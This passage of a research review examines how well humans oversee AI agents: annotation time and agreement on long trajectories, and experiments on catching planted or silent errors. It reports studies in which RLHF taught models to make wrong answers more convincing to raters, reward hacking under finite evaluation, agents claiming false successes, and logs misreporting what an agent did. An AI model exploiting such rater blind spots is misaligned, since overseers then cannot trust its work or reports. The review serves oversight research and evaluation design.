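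They also prove that no monitor can detect it from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and scores would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. The proof excludes outside knowledge, so a monitor designed to flag deleted invoices could do better. They propose supplying such knowledge through *audits*, which determine whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. In the language-model experiment, a correction based on audits reversed the fall in correctness. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from the same asymmetry. Failing a unit test is good evidence that code is wrong, but passing all the available tests shows only that they found no error.

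Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply an older result from economics to evaluation by both human raters and programs. An agent with limited effort, whose behaviour depends at least partly on its evaluation, puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang argue that evaluations leave out more as the agent gets more tools, because each tool and each pair of interacting tools adds something to check. If one pair in ten interacts, 10 tools give 14.5 things to check on average and 100 tools give 595. An evaluation with one check per tool would cover 69% of them with 10 tools and 17% with 100. However, they assumed this growth in their model and did not measure it in real systems. The percentages also give a trivial interaction the same weight as a deleted archive, so a few well-chosen checks could protect most of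 what matters even at 17% coverage.

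## How long experts take to annotate trajectories, and how often they agree

The theory of partly hidden work assumes that a rater has read the trajectory and reached a settled view of it. A rater facing hundreds of steps may do neither. Since 2025, several research groups have had people read whole trajectories, mostly to produce reference labels for testing model judges, and have recorded how long the reading took and how often two readers agreed. The groups were not studying the readers, so they gave them whatever help was available and often discarded trajectories on which the readers could not settle. The times and agreement rates also depend heavily on what the readers had to decide.

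### Finding the step that went wrong

Marking every error in a trajectory is the most laborious annotation task. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging reviewed 148 traces of agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. Each trace is a series of *spans*, which record single units of activity such as a call to the model or a tool. For every error, the annotators noted the span, error type, evidence and impact. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace.

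Annotators spent about 30 minutes on a first reading of a research trace and 40 on a bug fix. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the totals to roughly 110 and 120 minutes. The raw log of an average bug fix is about 617,000 tokens long and would take some 30 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Much of that is probably formatting and repeated text, but the annotators must still have skimmed a lot to finish in 40 minutes. They also did not look up anything outside the trace, such as a web page that the agent had relied on, which would have taken even longer.

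Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement from a review of 63 traces, in which reviewers changed the labels on 5.3% of spans in the research traces and 5.6% in the bug-fix traces. This is a weaker test than having two people label the same trace separately, because a reviewer who sees a finished label only has to find it acceptable. About 70% of all spans had no marked error, so leaving a span unchanged often meant agreeing that nothing was wrong with it. In the bug-fix traces, a third of the changes concerned wasted resources, such as repeated calls to the same tool, which a reader notices only by remembering what the agent did earlier.

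Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked for a single step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question, and the annotators named the agent and the step responsible. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the trajectory that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step $t$ and all later steps had been correct too. Step $t$ is a *decisive error* if $\tau$ fails and $\tau^{(t)}$ succeeds, and where several steps qualify, the answer is the earliest:

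$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Nobody runs $\tau^{(t)}$, so the annotator has to imagine it. In the billing task, the annotator has to imagine what the agent would have done in the 330 steps after step 70 if it had read the function correctly. Taken literally, the definition is also too broad, because correcting even a harmless early slip leads to success when everything after step $t$ goes right. Annotators therefore have to decide for themselves which mistakes mattered, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of a mistake can be subtle and even subjective.

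Three experts on AI agents spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours annotating the logs, a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. In the first round they divided the logs equally, about 61 each. They then discussed the labels they had marked as uncertain, between 15% and 30% depending on the expert, until everyone agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. If the 84.3 hours include these later rounds, the first reading took less than 27 minutes per log. A large part of the effort went into checking sources. When an agent had failed to find something on the web, the expert had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

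Most of these logs were short. In 126 of them, software had assembled the team of agents, and none of those logs exceeded ten steps. The other 58 came from a hand-built system and averaged 52 steps. Zhang and colleagues ran that system on only 30 randomly chosen questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, because its long logs were too complex to annotate for the full set. The estimate of half an hour per log therefore comes from a dataset with few long trajectories. The dataset also has no overall agreement rate, because only one expert labelled each log at first and the experts voted only on the uncertain ones.

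*LongRCA Bench* provides such a rate for much longer trajectories. Its 22 annotators, master's and doctoral students in computer science, worked on failed attempts that averaged 156 steps. They looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that no later step repaired. Steps that only carried an existing error forward did not count. One annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes, or 12 to 15 seconds per step. To help the students navigate the log, a language model summarized what happened in each part without suggesting a cause.

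Two or more students independently labelled 294 of the trajectories. In 66.1% of pairs, they blamed the same role (member of the agent team), and in 40.3% they chose exactly the same step. Counting steps up to five apart as agreement raises the step figure only to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of pairs the chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Students who blamed the same role chose the same step 59% of the time, while those who blamed different roles typically chose steps 42 apart, so much of the disagreement was about who was at fault.

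Practice may improve agreement. In a calibration round on 100 trajectories, the same group of annotators had chosen the same step in only 24.7% of pairs. Some of those trajectories were different, so the two rates are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Two experts resolved the remaining disagreements in the main round. A final check excluded 60 of 1,200 trajectories because their cause remained ambiguous or their labels were invalid or poorly supported.

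### A hotel price that survived every check

One case from *LongRCA Bench* shows why the right step can be hard to find. A user asked a team of agents to plan a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. The attempt took 223 steps. At step 72, a search returned prices for several places to stay, with no indication of whether they were per night or for the whole visit. The task comes from the TravelPlanner benchmark, where these prices are per night.

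The lodging agent then wrote down five candidates in steps 73 to 77, each time treating the nightly price as the total for two nights. Step 74 lists a one-bedroom flat at "$317 for 2 nights". At step 83 the agent compared the candidates and recommended this flat, and at step 86 the planning agent assigned the apparently remaining money to food and activities.

The agents then missed several chances to catch the error. A verifying agent approved the budget. When the transport plans changed, it checked the lodging again and read the price the same way. Near the end, the managing agent found a real mistake in the budget and reduced the amount for food and activities from $357 to $257, but it left the lodging at $317. The final itinerary, at step 220, lists the flat for both nights without a price.

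Two nights actually cost $634. With flights at $596, the trip comes to $1,230 before the traveller has eaten anything.

The agents' checks kept relying on an earlier, incorrect figure, so the corrected budget could add up and still be wrong. A rater who checks the sums would rely on the same figure, and one who reads only the itinerary would see no lodging price to check. To find the error, a rater has to go back almost 150 steps and know the benchmark's pricing rule, which is not in the search result. TravelPlanner's automatic evaluator also missed the error, because it failed the itinerary on common-sense grounds and never ran the budget test.

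Even an annotator who understands all of this might not match the reference label, which is step 73 because the misreading first appears there. The flat that broke the budget enters at step 74, and the log does not show that the second note depended on the first. An annotator who chose step 74 would have found the same error but would still count as disagreeing about the exact step.

### What happens to agreement when hard cases are dropped

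Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *TRAJDEBUG*. For each failed trajectory in their dataset, TrajErrBench, three annotators from a trained pool of 20 chose the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. On 400 customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, averaging 29 steps, pairs of annotators chose the same step 91.2% of the time. On 86 coding tasks, averaging 120 steps, they did so 66.7% of the time. The kappas, 0.91 and 0.67, are almost the same as these percentages because annotators would rarely choose the same step by chance.

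However, the coding figure excludes the hardest cases. The annotators labelled 110 coding trajectories, but all three chose different steps on 24 of them. Qi and colleagues dropped these and calculated agreement on the other 86. Including the 24 as cases of no agreement lowers the rate from 66.7% to about 52%. The published figures also imply that all three annotators agreed on about 43 of the 110 trajectories, and only two agreed on another 43.

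Dropping such cases makes sense for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but it would introduce bias in a training reward, because an agent in training also produces ambiguous trajectories that need scores.

The annotators also had more help than a rater would normally get. They saw why the attempt had failed, such as which tests the code did not pass, and they saw the steps three language models proposed as the cause. The final labels matched GPT-5.4's proposal on 55.8% of the coding trajectories. When Qi and colleagues later tested the same model without the failure details, it found the labelled step in 10.5%. With the same change, Gemini-3.1-Pro's match rate on the customer-service tasks fell from 76.8% to 52.5%.

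The failure details may simply make the step much easier to find. But the annotators could also see the models' first answers when they chose, and they may have adopted some of them. Qi and colleagues point out that no single model consistently determined the labels, which makes wholesale copying unlikely but doesn't rule out a weaker influence. If three people read the same three suggestions, some of their agreement may come from those suggestions. Measuring how much would require a comparison with annotators who worked without them.

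### Deciding whether the task was done

Agreement is generally higher when people only judge whether the agent completed the task. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports kappas of 0.86 and 0.88 for this judgment on two computer-use agents. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same benchmark, reports a kappa of 0.77 for a third agent, with raw agreement of 89.2%. Ten graduate students in AI read the instruction, actions and screenshots and marked each item of a rubric (a written list of criteria) as pass or fail. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every item. For these three agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the trajectories.

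The lowest of the three kappas may be the most informative. In a separate sample, people judged that the third agent had completed 40.5% of its tasks, while the agent with a kappa of 0.88 had completed only 11.6%. An agent that fails almost everything probably leaves many obvious failures, while a more capable one leaves more attempts that nearly succeeded. If raters' verdicts served as a reward, they would have to tell those attempts apart from real successes.

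In a larger study, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students in computer science judged 1,128 attempts by agents on websites, phones and desktop computers, some of them 100 steps long. Three students independently judged each attempt after going through every screenshot, thought and action, and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the attempts, and pairs of students agreed on 83.3% on average. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and decided them by discussion.

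With verdicts split roughly 43 to 57 between success and failure, 83.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. Sun and colleagues report 0.797 for a calibrated version of Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic. The kappa is lower than in *CUA-Recovery*, but it covers all the attempts that the students labelled, including 109 that reviewers later discarded for residual quality problems. Peer screening had already removed ambiguous instructions, which left about 800 of roughly 1,500 candidates. Agreement would probably be lower on the vaguer requests that people make in everyday use.

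The whole process took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes per attempt. Those 43 minutes include three readings and the senior reviews, so a single reading took at most about 14 minutes on average. The students who searched for causes in *LongRCA Bench* needed 30 to 40 minutes per trajectory, but their trajectories were mostly longer.

OSReward also provides rare evidence of label accuracy. To build a subset of hard cases, senior reviewers rechecked 373 attempts, many of which the students had originally disagreed on. They found that 18, or nearly 5%, had the wrong label, even though three annotators had already judged each attempt and any disagreements had gone to a joint review. The error rate is probably lower on ordinary attempts. Because the senior reviewers were also human, they could more easily correct a slip than a mistake that anyone would make from the same screenshots.

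Many of the hard cases were *false successes*, in which the agent says it has finished and the record reads as if it had. Sun and colleagues write that such runs briefly fooled even trained annotators. The best of 27 model judges was right on 89.7% of all attempts but only 69.7% of the hard ones. A judge that called every hard case a failure would score about the same on them.

AgentRewardBench is similar in size, with annotations of 1,302 web-agent trajectories, and also tests how well model judges match people. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), it has no detailed categories of error, so it cannot show whether people who agree that an attempt failed also agree on what went wrong.

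### Comparing finished work

The best recent figures on comparisons come from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation compare finished pieces of work, such as reports or spreadsheets, and each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The experts agree with one another 71% of the time, and an automatic grader's judgments match theirs 66% of the time.

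WebGPT's labellers agreed on 73% of their comparisons after about ten minutes each. GDPval's graders had far more expertise and spent more than six times as long on each comparison, but they did not agree more often. Their agreement might have been much lower without the extra time and expertise, because professional work is harder to judge than short answers to questions from a web forum. Agreement also depends on how similar the two items are. Still, the results suggest that more time and expertise will not remove most of the disagreement between raters.

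Like WebGPT's labellers, GDPval's experts compare the product, not the process. None of these groups had people compare two whole trajectories, although a reward model for long agent tasks would need such comparisons to take the process into account. We can therefore only guess how long one would take. At the pace of *LongRCA Bench*, reading both trajectories would take 60 to 80 minutes, and weighing them against each other would take additional time.

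### Why people agree more about completion than about causes

| Source | What annotators decided | Length of trajectory | Agreement between pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether the task was completed | Up to 150 steps | 89–99% | 0.77–0.88 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the task was completed | Up to 100 steps | 83% | About 0.66 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Step that caused the failure | 29 steps on average | 91% | 0.91 |
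| Qi and colleagues, coding, all 110 | Step that caused the failure | About 120 steps on average | About 52% | About 0.5 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Step that caused the failure | 156 steps on average | 40% | About 0.4 |

On longer trajectories, the gap between the two kinds of question remains even after kappa's correction for chance.

Part of the reason is that evidence of an error often appears long after the step that caused it. Hu and colleagues examined 619 failed attempts and found that the median delay before the error became explicit was 17 steps. The error became explicit in 602 of the attempts, and in 60% of those it did so only at the last step. Someone judging completion can start from the final state and compare it with the rubric, but someone looking for the cause also has to work backwards through steps that looked reasonable at the time.

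Failed trajectories also contain many mistakes that did not cause the failure. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues had three computer-science undergraduates inspect every step of 50 failed trajectories. All three agreed on 381 mistakes, or 7.6 per trajectory. Of the 331 that were not critical, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% remained but did no harm. The rest persisted until the end, so they were plausible candidates for the cause. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step contained a mistake and only 0.38 on what became of the mistake, which an annotator has to judge by following it through everything that came after.

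The third difficulty is that people can agree on what happened and still disagree about responsibility. If a planning agent gives a vague instruction and another agent misinterprets it, either could be to blame. Under *LongRCA Bench*'s rule, the instruction is at fault if it already contains the error, and the agent carrying it out is at fault if it adds the error. Even with this rule, the students blamed different roles in a third of pairs. Qi and colleagues found similar disagreement about what kind of mistake the critical step was. On coding tasks, pairs agreed only 52.4% of the time on whether the step conflicted with the task, the earlier history or itself, less often than they agreed on which step was critical.

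Completion verdicts avoid much of this because someone has decided in advance what counts as success. In the customer-service tasks, however, people agreed about causes as often as others agree about completion. These trajectories were short, and the annotators had the models' suggestions. They also knew which conditions on the final database the agent had violated, which gave them a specific wrong entry to trace back. Hu and colleagues went further and built tasks for which software can compute the correct value at every step, so finding the cause mostly means looking for the first place where the agent's values differ from the correct ones. People still checked the result, but they no longer had to work out what each step should have produced. Annotators can therefore locate errors in some cases, but they seem to need a reference that most real tasks lack.

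Agreement between annotators does not show that the step they chose was the real cause. Shen and colleagues could test that only by restarting the agent. The agreement tests in TrajErrBench and *LongRCA Bench* included no restarts, so a shared habit, such as blaming the first odd-looking step, would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Whether length itself is the problem

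In the table, agreement on causes is lower for longer trajectories, with kappa falling from 0.91 at 29 steps to about 0.4 at 156, but length may not be the reason. The short trajectories are conversations with customers under a written policy, and the long ones include repairs to large code bases. The groups also used different annotators, instructions and kinds of help, and they recorded steps differently. For this reason, *LongRCA Bench* warns against treating length alone as a measure of difficulty.

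None of these studies varies trajectory length while keeping everything else fixed. HORIZON, a 2026 benchmark that *LongRCA Bench* describes, comes closest by varying how many steps a task inherently requires. But it is designed to study how agents fail, and people reviewed only 40 of its 1,995 trajectories. To test the effect on raters directly, researchers could add harmless steps to some copies of a trajectory with a known error and give the different versions to different people.

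Most of the evidence on length comes from model judges. Zhang and colleagues divided the logs of their hand-built system into five groups by length and found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got worse at finding the labelled step as the logs got longer. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy was close to zero with all three methods they tried. In *LongRCA Bench*, which used a 2026 model, all six methods did worse in every longer group than in the shortest, but the decline was not steady, and the best method improved from 18.6% to 23.6% between the last two groups.

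Comparing trajectories from the same source removes some of the differences between tasks. On the coding tasks in *LongRCA Bench*, the best method found the labelled step in 50% of the logs with the least text and 21% of those with the most. The number of steps after the error had a less consistent effect. On the travel-planning tasks, the same method did slightly better when the error was further from the end. This suggests that the amount of text may matter more than the distance between the error and the failure. But harder tasks tend to produce more text, even within one source. Some of the method's apparent mistakes may also be mistakes in the human labels, which are probably less reliable on long logs.

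How much a judge reads at once may also matter. Madvil and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation software, tested GPT-5.4 on the traces from TRAIL. When the model read a whole trace at once, 29% of the spans it flagged in the research traces matched an error the annotators had marked. When it assessed the spans one at a time, with separate checks of the agent's overall behaviour, 82% matched. On the longer bug-fixing traces, the figure rose from 7% to 86%. The model and the traces were the same, so much of the difficulty came from how the judge received the material. Human annotators might also benefit from reading a trace in smaller pieces, but a reader who sees only one piece at a time could miss an error like the hotel price, where each later step agrees with the one before it.

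## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's errors

Annotation studies can usually check a verdict only against another person's opinion. In an experiment, researchers can plant a fault, or choose work that failed an independent test, and count how many people find the fault. These experiments need many verdicts on the same material, so they use much shorter work than the 156-step logs in *LongRCA Bench*, often a single function or a task of a dozen steps.

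### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to see. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the kind of training that Christiano and colleagues introduced. Wen and Zhong's team used two small models, with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve puzzles.

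Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for human raters to assign rewards during training. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on this kind of argument and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they used a simple rule that gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

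People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the stories, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table gives the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

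| Task and reward | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models got hardly any better at the tasks. Raters tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540). In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its errors were easier to find. This is close to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, but with real people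 instead of simulated raters.

How often ordinary training would have this effect is in dispute. After reviewing the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the stories. The software also cut the stories given to the model in training so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. When neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to answer, training can only make the answers sound better. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only this setting and did not repeat the human part of the study. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

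The criticism does not change the finding that raters accepted polished wrong answers far more often than clumsy ones, whatever made those answers polished. But the experiment used single answers from small models, and the raters had no trajectory to inspect.

### A web agent and its log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft that used traces from a working agent, Magentic-UI. The agent browses the web and runs code while displaying its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

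In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people want to do other things while an agent works. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In the failed pizza order, the trace misled the participant, who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the cart held three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Because the log itself was wrong, the participant could have caught the error only by checking the browser. In the aquarium task, the agent's most common mistake was to estimate the child's price when it could not find it. This happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of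 them went on to get the right answer.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. Many who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

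The third study compared the ordinary display with an interface built around the specification. The new interface linked each requirement to the relevant part of the log and the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

Participants were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the old one. The effect size (Hedges' *g*) was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface, not from catching more errors.

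Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271 ($g = -0.65$, interval −1.54 to 0.12). But those who missed one were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6 ($g = 0.85$, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With 11 misses with each interface, the true effect on confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

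Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that people were more confident because the ticks beside the requirements reassured them. The ticks followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. This kind of display makes a log like the one for the pizza order easier to read, but it doesn't make the log more accurate.

### Silent defects in working code

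Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, controlled the faults more tightly. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, which made an automatic check fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed the check. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could not hand in a task until the check passed, though the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functionality.

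Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of twelve people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of twelve fixed a timetable function that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. The study has no comparable detection rate for visible failures because the check forced everyone to deal with them, but Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified these failures.

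People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether the defect survived or not.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking of their own beyond the compulsory check, but they often checked the wrong things. In six of the 43 failures, the participant relied on the compulsory check alone, and in 23 they added only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its work. In five, they tested for a different fault. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

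The billing function runs correctly on the supplied example and on a test with a cancelled charge. To find the defect by testing, someone has to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total is not zero. An engineer reviewing the three-hour repair of the discount bug would face the same difficulty, since the agent's own tests all pass and only a test with a customer who holds both discounts would show whether the repair works.

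### Separating the causes

A rater may miss an error because they had too little time, stopped paying attention, lacked the expertise, or had a trace that did not contain the evidence. These causes need different remedies. For example, giving raters more time does not help if the log shows the wrong items in a shopping cart. Most of the experiments involve several of these causes at once.

Missing evidence is the cause that researchers have isolated best. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems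 fine to anyone who does not know how the file was made.

Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's rules.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
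| Details, the user's rule and the full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

When people could see the rule and the log, the share of unsafe actions they approved fell from 55.0% to 32.5%. Their approvals of safe actions fell only slightly, so they had not just become stricter. The study added the rule and the log together, so some of the improvement may come from reminding people what the user wanted. People still approved about a third of the unsafe actions, even though they had every relevant fact in front of them and the workflows had at most 12 steps.

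*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. The study concerns agents checking themselves, but it suggests that a rater with the complete record would often have evidence of the error. Raters who see a prepared trace would have that evidence only if whoever prepared the trace kept it in.

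The effect of time is much harder to assess, because none of these experiments gave people different time limits for the same work. Wen and colleagues' raters almost certainly had too little time. They had three minutes, and a story of 5,000 tokens takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Even before the models' training, the raters' verdicts on the stories were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

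In the other studies, people chose when to stop. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study had five minutes and took just under four on average. Those in the coding study moved on when they were satisfied, after an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it. These figures suggest that people who miss an error often do not feel they need more time. They do not show that five more minutes would have helped those people catch the defect, because finding a defect creates more work and so lengthens the task.

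The best evidence on attention comes from the order of the tasks in the coding study. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Their skills had not changed, so plausibly the failure put them on guard and a single success was enough to relax them. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The second group had only six people, and although the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, it was only just significant ($p = 0.046$ in the main test). Across all task orders, people fixed about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

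The researchers also looked for outward signs of inattention. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups. Employers would learn little about raters' vigilance from how busy they looked.

Expertise clearly matters, though researchers cannot assign it at random. In the coding study, the six beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57% (a rank correlation of 0.34, $p = 0.041$). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so how competent raters feel is a poor guide to which work to give them.

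Programmers often miss errors even when all the evidence is on one screen. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are single statements that a program's output must satisfy. Each participant saw a short function, its description and one assertion, and decided whether the assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both judgements, at around 4 out of 5.

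One of the paper's examples shows why this is hard. A function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compares every pair of numbers but skips pairs with equal values, to avoid comparing a number with itself. Given the list 2, 2, 9 and a threshold of 1, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion fails because it skipped the two 2s. The assertion is only one line of code, yet a careful reader can still miss the mistake. So people would presumably still miss some of the errors they overlook in long trajectories if the trajectories were short.

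### Help for raters

The main reply to these results is that raters can be given help. Someone can prepare the trace for them, specify what a correct result requires, or have a second model do part of the checking. People who defend human oversight of capable systems generally have assisted raters in mind, so poor results from unassisted raters do not settle whether such oversight can work.

Connecting the facts in a trace for reviewers probably helps somewhat. The best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study held the same facts as the full log but joined them into one statement, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. Unsafe approvals fell from 32.5% to 24.2%, and people decided faster. After adjustment the reduction was 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) ran from a reduction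 of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the improvement is likely but not established. The interface made no difference for violations that depended on a chain across several steps, where help would matter most for long trajectories. People approved 7 of 30 of these with either display.

The statement in that study was always correct, and a separate record of the agent's actions supported it, but help from a language model can be wrong. Kaufman and colleagues added written explanations to some of their assertions and found no overall benefit. Explanations that misdescribed the assertion multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 0.58 compared with good explanations. They also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation.

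Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea most thoroughly in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They call the goal *amplified oversight*, which means using AI to help people supervise systems that may surpass them. Paid raters from the research site Prolific judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

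On 1,918 sentences, the automated fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Using the raters' judgments for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

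The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the sentences that were hard for it. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did no worse than without help where it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% where the verdict was right, but where it was wrong, raters tended to accept it and did significantly worse than unassisted raters. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When a larger group of raters worked with the quotations alone and the researchers combined their votes with the fact-checker's, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

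So raters gained most from help that left the judgment to them. WebGPT's raters also had quoted passages to work from, but the model they were judging had chosen those passages, whereas the fact-checker's quotations came from a system that was not being judged.

The benefit did not last. In a later wave of the experiment, unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference for these more practised raters, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate ($p = 0.004$). Designers of rating aids would have to keep testing them as raters improve.

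A follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), extended the work to nine datasets and more than 420 lay raters, with GPT-5-mini as the assistant, and had less encouraging results. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing raters its two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. Raters gained 17.4 points on questions where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so they were mostly adopting good suggestions and seldom overruling bad ones.

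Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and gave raters only the parts where it was unsure. This produced a gain of 25 points on a small sample of questions about long texts, but it didn't help with questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. There, the smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether anything suspicious was going on. Raters of a long trajectory could easily make the same mistake by checking each of the agent's 400 steps for correctness without asking why it was deleting invoices.

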